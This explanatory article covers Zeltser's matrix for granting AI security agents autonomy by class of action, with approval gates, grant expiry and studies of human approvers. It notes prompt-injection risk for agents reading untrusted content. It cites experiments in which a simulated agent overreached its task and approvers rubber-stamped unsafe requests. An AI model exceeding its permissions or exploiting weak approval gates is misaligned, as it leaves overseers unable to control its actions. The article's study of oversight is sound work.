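Zeltser adapted his autonomy levels from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| L1 | Advisory | Recommends and drafts | Performs every action |
| L2 | Supervised | Performs actions | Approves each one beforehand |
| L3 | Conditional | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions |
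| L4 | Independent | Acts alone | Audits the actions afterwards |

He sees the biggest jump in authority between L2 and L3, where the agent starts acting without approval for each action.

Zeltser divides an agent's actions into five classes, each with its own level. Read covers queries of data such as logs and mailboxes. Write covers changes that the agent can itself reverse, such as disabling an account. Send covers communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent, and Spend covers committing money, API credits or cloud capacity. Delete covers removing something, or destroying information that only a saved copy or a rebuild could restore. A grant is a recorded permission to take one class of action at one level. A leader might let an agent read logs at L4 but hold everything else at L2.

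If an action falls into several classes, the lowest of their levels applies. An agent with Write at L3 and Send at L2 needs approval for an action that changes a system and also notifies a customer.

### Telling a write from a delete

To separate these two classes, Zeltser has the team list every change an action makes inside the system. For each change, the team asks whether the agent can undo it in that same system with the authority it already has. Restoring from a backup doesn't count. The team also asks whether the system schedules a purge that will happen unless someone intervenes. If the agent can undo every change and no purge is scheduled, the action is a Write; otherwise it is a Delete.

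Isolating a computer cuts it off from the network, but the agent can reconnect it at any time, so isolation is a Write. Killing a process is a Delete because the contents of its memory are gone, even if the program restarts. Quarantining a file is also a Delete because the agent can move the file back only until the security product erases it, after a set number of days.

Zeltser added the clock question after publishing the guide. The August version of the *Security Autonomy Matrix* classed file quarantine as a Delete because recovery relied on a saved copy. The deadline for recovery is a better reason, since an agent that can fetch the copy itself can undo the quarantine until then.

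The level depends on more than the action's class. Zeltser would give an agent more freedom to kill a stuck web server than to kill a suspicious program, because killing the program could erase encryption keys in its memory that investigators need. A Write can also do lasting harm. Giving someone access to a system is a Write because the agent can withdraw the access, but withdrawing it doesn't undo what the person did in the meantime.

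### Which actions need approval

Zeltser considers an action's blast radius and reversibility when deciding whether a person should approve it. *Blast radius* is how much damage a mistake could cause, from affecting one user to affecting the whole business. *Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the action fast enough to limit the damage. Turning off a firewall rule in a test lab might inconvenience a few engineers, but doing so on a production system might affect customers.

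Zeltser's example of an agent that removes phishing messages shows why reversibility depends on people as well as software. Suppose the agent moves messages to a quarantine that the email product empties after 30 days. If someone reviews the removals weekly, they have about three weeks left to restore a wrongly removed message. With a quarterly review, roughly two-thirds of the mistakes would be permanent because the quarantine would be emptied before anyone looked. Zeltser would therefore allow the agent more autonomy with the weekly review, although the action is a Delete in both cases.

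Even a weekly review may be too slow for some messages. Restoring a contract offer after its deadline doesn't help much. A team should compare the review interval with both the quarantine period and how quickly a missing message causes harm.

Agents that read untrusted content are at risk of prompt injection, so for them Zeltser would keep every class of action whose mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse at L2 or below. If a grant has to stay above L2, he would tighten its limits, for example by restricting which systems the agent can change. The phishing agent is one of these agents. Being able to restore quarantined messages makes its wrong removals less serious, but it doesn't make it safe to let the agent send email on its own.

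### The endpoint-isolation row

Each row of the matrix records five decisions:

- the autonomy level for each class of action
- the person accountable for the agent's actions
- the gate, meaning which actions a person approves, overrides or rolls back, and who does so
- the remaining risk and the safeguard that limits it
- the events that reopen the decision, and the date when the grants expire

One of Zeltser's sample rows covers endpoint isolation, in which an agent disconnects a workstation or server after a detection. He invented the values as illustrations, so they aren't tested thresholds.

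In this row, the agent reads at L4 and isolates machines at L2. The manager of the security operations centre is accountable, with an on-call incident response lead after hours. An analyst approves each isolation, and the incident response lead approves any that involves a server or more than five workstations. The agent could still cut off a machine the business depends on, so every isolation alerts the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a machine in minutes.

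If the agent isolates machines accurately for one quarter, that is grounds for raising it to L3. It could then isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval, but only after a high-confidence detection. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for keeping the agent at L2 or returning it there.

A quarter without mistakes may be weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it appears. If an agent isolated 20 machines and was right every time, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 correct isolations, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Zeltser sets no minimum number of isolations. The number also matters when an agent makes mistakes, since two errors are 20% of ten isolations but only 0.2% of a thousand.

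The record at L2 also reflects the analyst's work. If the analyst rejects a bad isolation request, the quarter's record gains no false isolation, even though the agent was wrong. Zeltser wants logs to include what a person approved or blocked. A team could use those logs to count rejected requests as the agent's errors, though he doesn't explicitly say to do so.

Approved requests are also ambiguous, because repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving", according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions. It is safer to check whether a later investigation confirmed that each isolated machine had a problem. Many teams would have to start measuring this, since only 17% of practitioners in the SANS survey tracked their AI's false-positive rate as a formal metric.

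A written grant also has no effect if the software can't enforce it. Zeltser acknowledges that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. He tells teams to use a manual check where the software can't do this, and to lower the grant if that doesn't work either. When an agent works in several workflows, he gives it a separate identity for each, so that the most permissive grant doesn't apply to them all.

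### Expiry and model changes

Every grant expires, and Zeltser suggests matching the default period to something the organisation already does, such as an annual policy review, though his sample row for cleaning up firewall rules uses six months. When a grant above L2 expires, it drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record.

The rule applies even to reading. An isolation agent whose grants expired over a weekend would need approval for every log query, which could seriously delay an investigation. Zeltser wants this inconvenience to push the accountable person to decide. But it could also give analysts so many requests that they start approving them out of habit, so renewing grants on time matters more than it might seem from the simple rule.

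A team should also revisit the decision after a significant change to the agent's model, because it granted permission based on the agent's behavior under the old model, and the agent might behave differently under the new one. Zeltser doesn't call for automatically reducing the agent's autonomy. But if a provider replaces its model every few months, a team that needs a full quarter of evidence may finish collecting it just as it goes out of date. Testing the new model on past incidents could help, but it won't show how the model handles new ones.

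### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Approval at L2 protects an organisation only if the approver notices when the agent is wrong. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this with 167 security analysts and Microsoft's phishing agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, while a control group of 52 worked without them. Another group received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent.

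The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono, who works at Microsoft, created errors by changing some verdicts. Each analyst's set included one phishing email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one legitimate email that it had supposedly flagged. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the wrongly cleared phishing emails, compared with 17% in the control group. Part of the gap may come from the order of the emails, since analysts who saw the verdicts got the flagged emails before the cleared ones.

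Approval at L2 wouldn't catch that kind of mistake. An agent that wrongly clears a phishing email doesn't request approval to remove it, so the approver has nothing to reject. Someone would have to review a sample of the emails the agent cleared.

The false alarms are closer to what an approver would see. Analysts who had the agent's verdicts called 54% of the wrongly flagged emails malicious, compared with 48% for the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Approvers who agreed with the agent this often would let through about half of its wrong removals, even if Bono is right to conclude that analysts don't rubber-stamp its malicious verdicts. The payment scheme probably contributed to the agreement, because analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and only one for a legitimate email. Each analyst also saw just one false alarm.

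The agent was still useful. Assuming that it made no errors and that analysts reviewed only the emails it flagged, Bono found that the analysts identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono recommends letting the agent close, without review, the emails it doesn't flag, which would give it more authority than Zeltser's L2 allows.

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Professionals may be less prone to this bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it, or none, in studies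 where experts did tasks from their own field. But the analysts in Bono's study were professionals too, which is a reason not to rely on this finding too much.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that analysts in a working security operations centre agreed with their AI assistant on 72 tickets and overruled it on seven. In all seven, the assistant called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had treated a request to a public address-lookup service as a sign of infection. A disagreement doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, so a team counting errors to decide whether an agent may act without approval would have to investigate these cases.

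What the approval screen shows also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from raw invoice data. A prompt showing only the next step hid the problem, because the recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary.

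Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional approval prompt. This fell to 32.5% when they also saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, and to 24.2% when the screen connected the relevant steps to the likely consequence. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. Better information also took longer to read, and the median decision time rose from about 16 seconds to 33. The volunteers weren't security analysts, but the result suggests that the strength of an L2 gate can depend heavily on what the approver sees.

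Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something closer to Zeltser's grants. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 20 percentage points less.

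The rules themselves allowed few excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions in this group happened because someone approved them when asked. Some people may have wanted the extra help, such as a $25 airport lounge pass. Still, the result is a warning for security leaders who fill a matrix with L2 grants and consider the problem solved, because an L2 grant leaves each decision to whoever answers the request.

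These experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about analysts who answer requests for months. Zeltser's approach should help because it requires approval only for actions that are hard to undo, so analysts have fewer requests to read carefully. Teams could also test their approvers by occasionally inserting a bad request that the software won't carry out.

### When attacks move faster than approvals

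The main objection to L2 is that an attacker can do a lot of damage while an agent waits for approval. In the SANS survey, 52% of practitioners expected autonomous AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than humans, and 45% expected AI attack agents that need no human input. These figures are expectations, not measured attack speeds, but even a human attacker has more time to act if the only approver is asleep.

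Zeltser argues that an agent can earn the right to act immediately within tight limits. Under the promoted isolation grant, it could contain a routine intrusion as soon as a high-confidence detection fires. This works well for small incidents, where a few people lose some working time if the isolation is wrong and the help desk can reverse it quickly.

This approach works less well for a fast attack on many machines. Zeltser has the agent check its whole plan against the grant before taking the first step. If it plans to isolate six workstations, it needs approval before isolating any of them, but if it finds the sixth only after isolating five, it asks for approval then. An agent that recognised a large outbreak immediately could therefore respond more slowly than one that discovered it machine by machine.

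The rule prevents a faulty detection from disconnecting half the company. A leader who worries more about ransomware could make an exception and let the agent isolate the first five machines while it waits for approval to isolate the rest. That would depart from Zeltser's rule, but it would limit the possible damage to what the leader had already accepted. Isolating the wrong server may be as disruptive as the attack, so for servers, a second on-call approver may be more useful than giving the agent more autonomy.

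### Other schemes and the missing results

Ahmad Mohsin and colleagues had already divided autonomy in security operations centres into five levels in 2025, also inspired by self-driving cars. Zeltser credits them and doesn't present his levels as new. He adds to their work by setting a level separately for each of his five classes of action and recording who is accountable and when the permission ends. Separate levels are useful for an agent that can safely search mailboxes but shouldn't delete anything from them without approval.

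Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is simpler than Zeltser's. It lists only small actions that are easy to undo, with an approver and written rollback steps for each. Listed actions run at machine speed, and anything else waits for a person. Zeltser says he and Fuller arrived at the idea independently. Fuller's list would probably be easier to use during an incident, and a small team that only wants to automate a few containment actions may not need more. Zeltser's matrix is more useful when an agent's authority varies between workflows or should grow over time.

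The same level number can mean different things in different schemes. Jim Reavis proposed six levels in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* in January 2026. At his Level 1, the AI carries out each action after a person approves it, which is L2 in Zeltser's matrix. A buyer whose vendor promises "Level 1" should ask which scale the vendor is using.

Zeltser considers the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* the closest counterpart to his classes of action. It combines three kinds of data access with three degrees of agency, but groups creating, modifying and deleting data as writing. An agent that edits tickets and one that purges mailboxes could therefore fall into the same category. Zeltser's separate Delete class avoids this, but gives the team more decisions to make and enforce.

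No organisation appears to have published results from using Zeltser's matrix. He released it on 24 August 2026, so even a team that adopted it that day would not have completed its first quarter until late November. A useful report would give how many actions an agent proposed, how many a person rejected and how many later proved wrong, before and after a promotion to L3.
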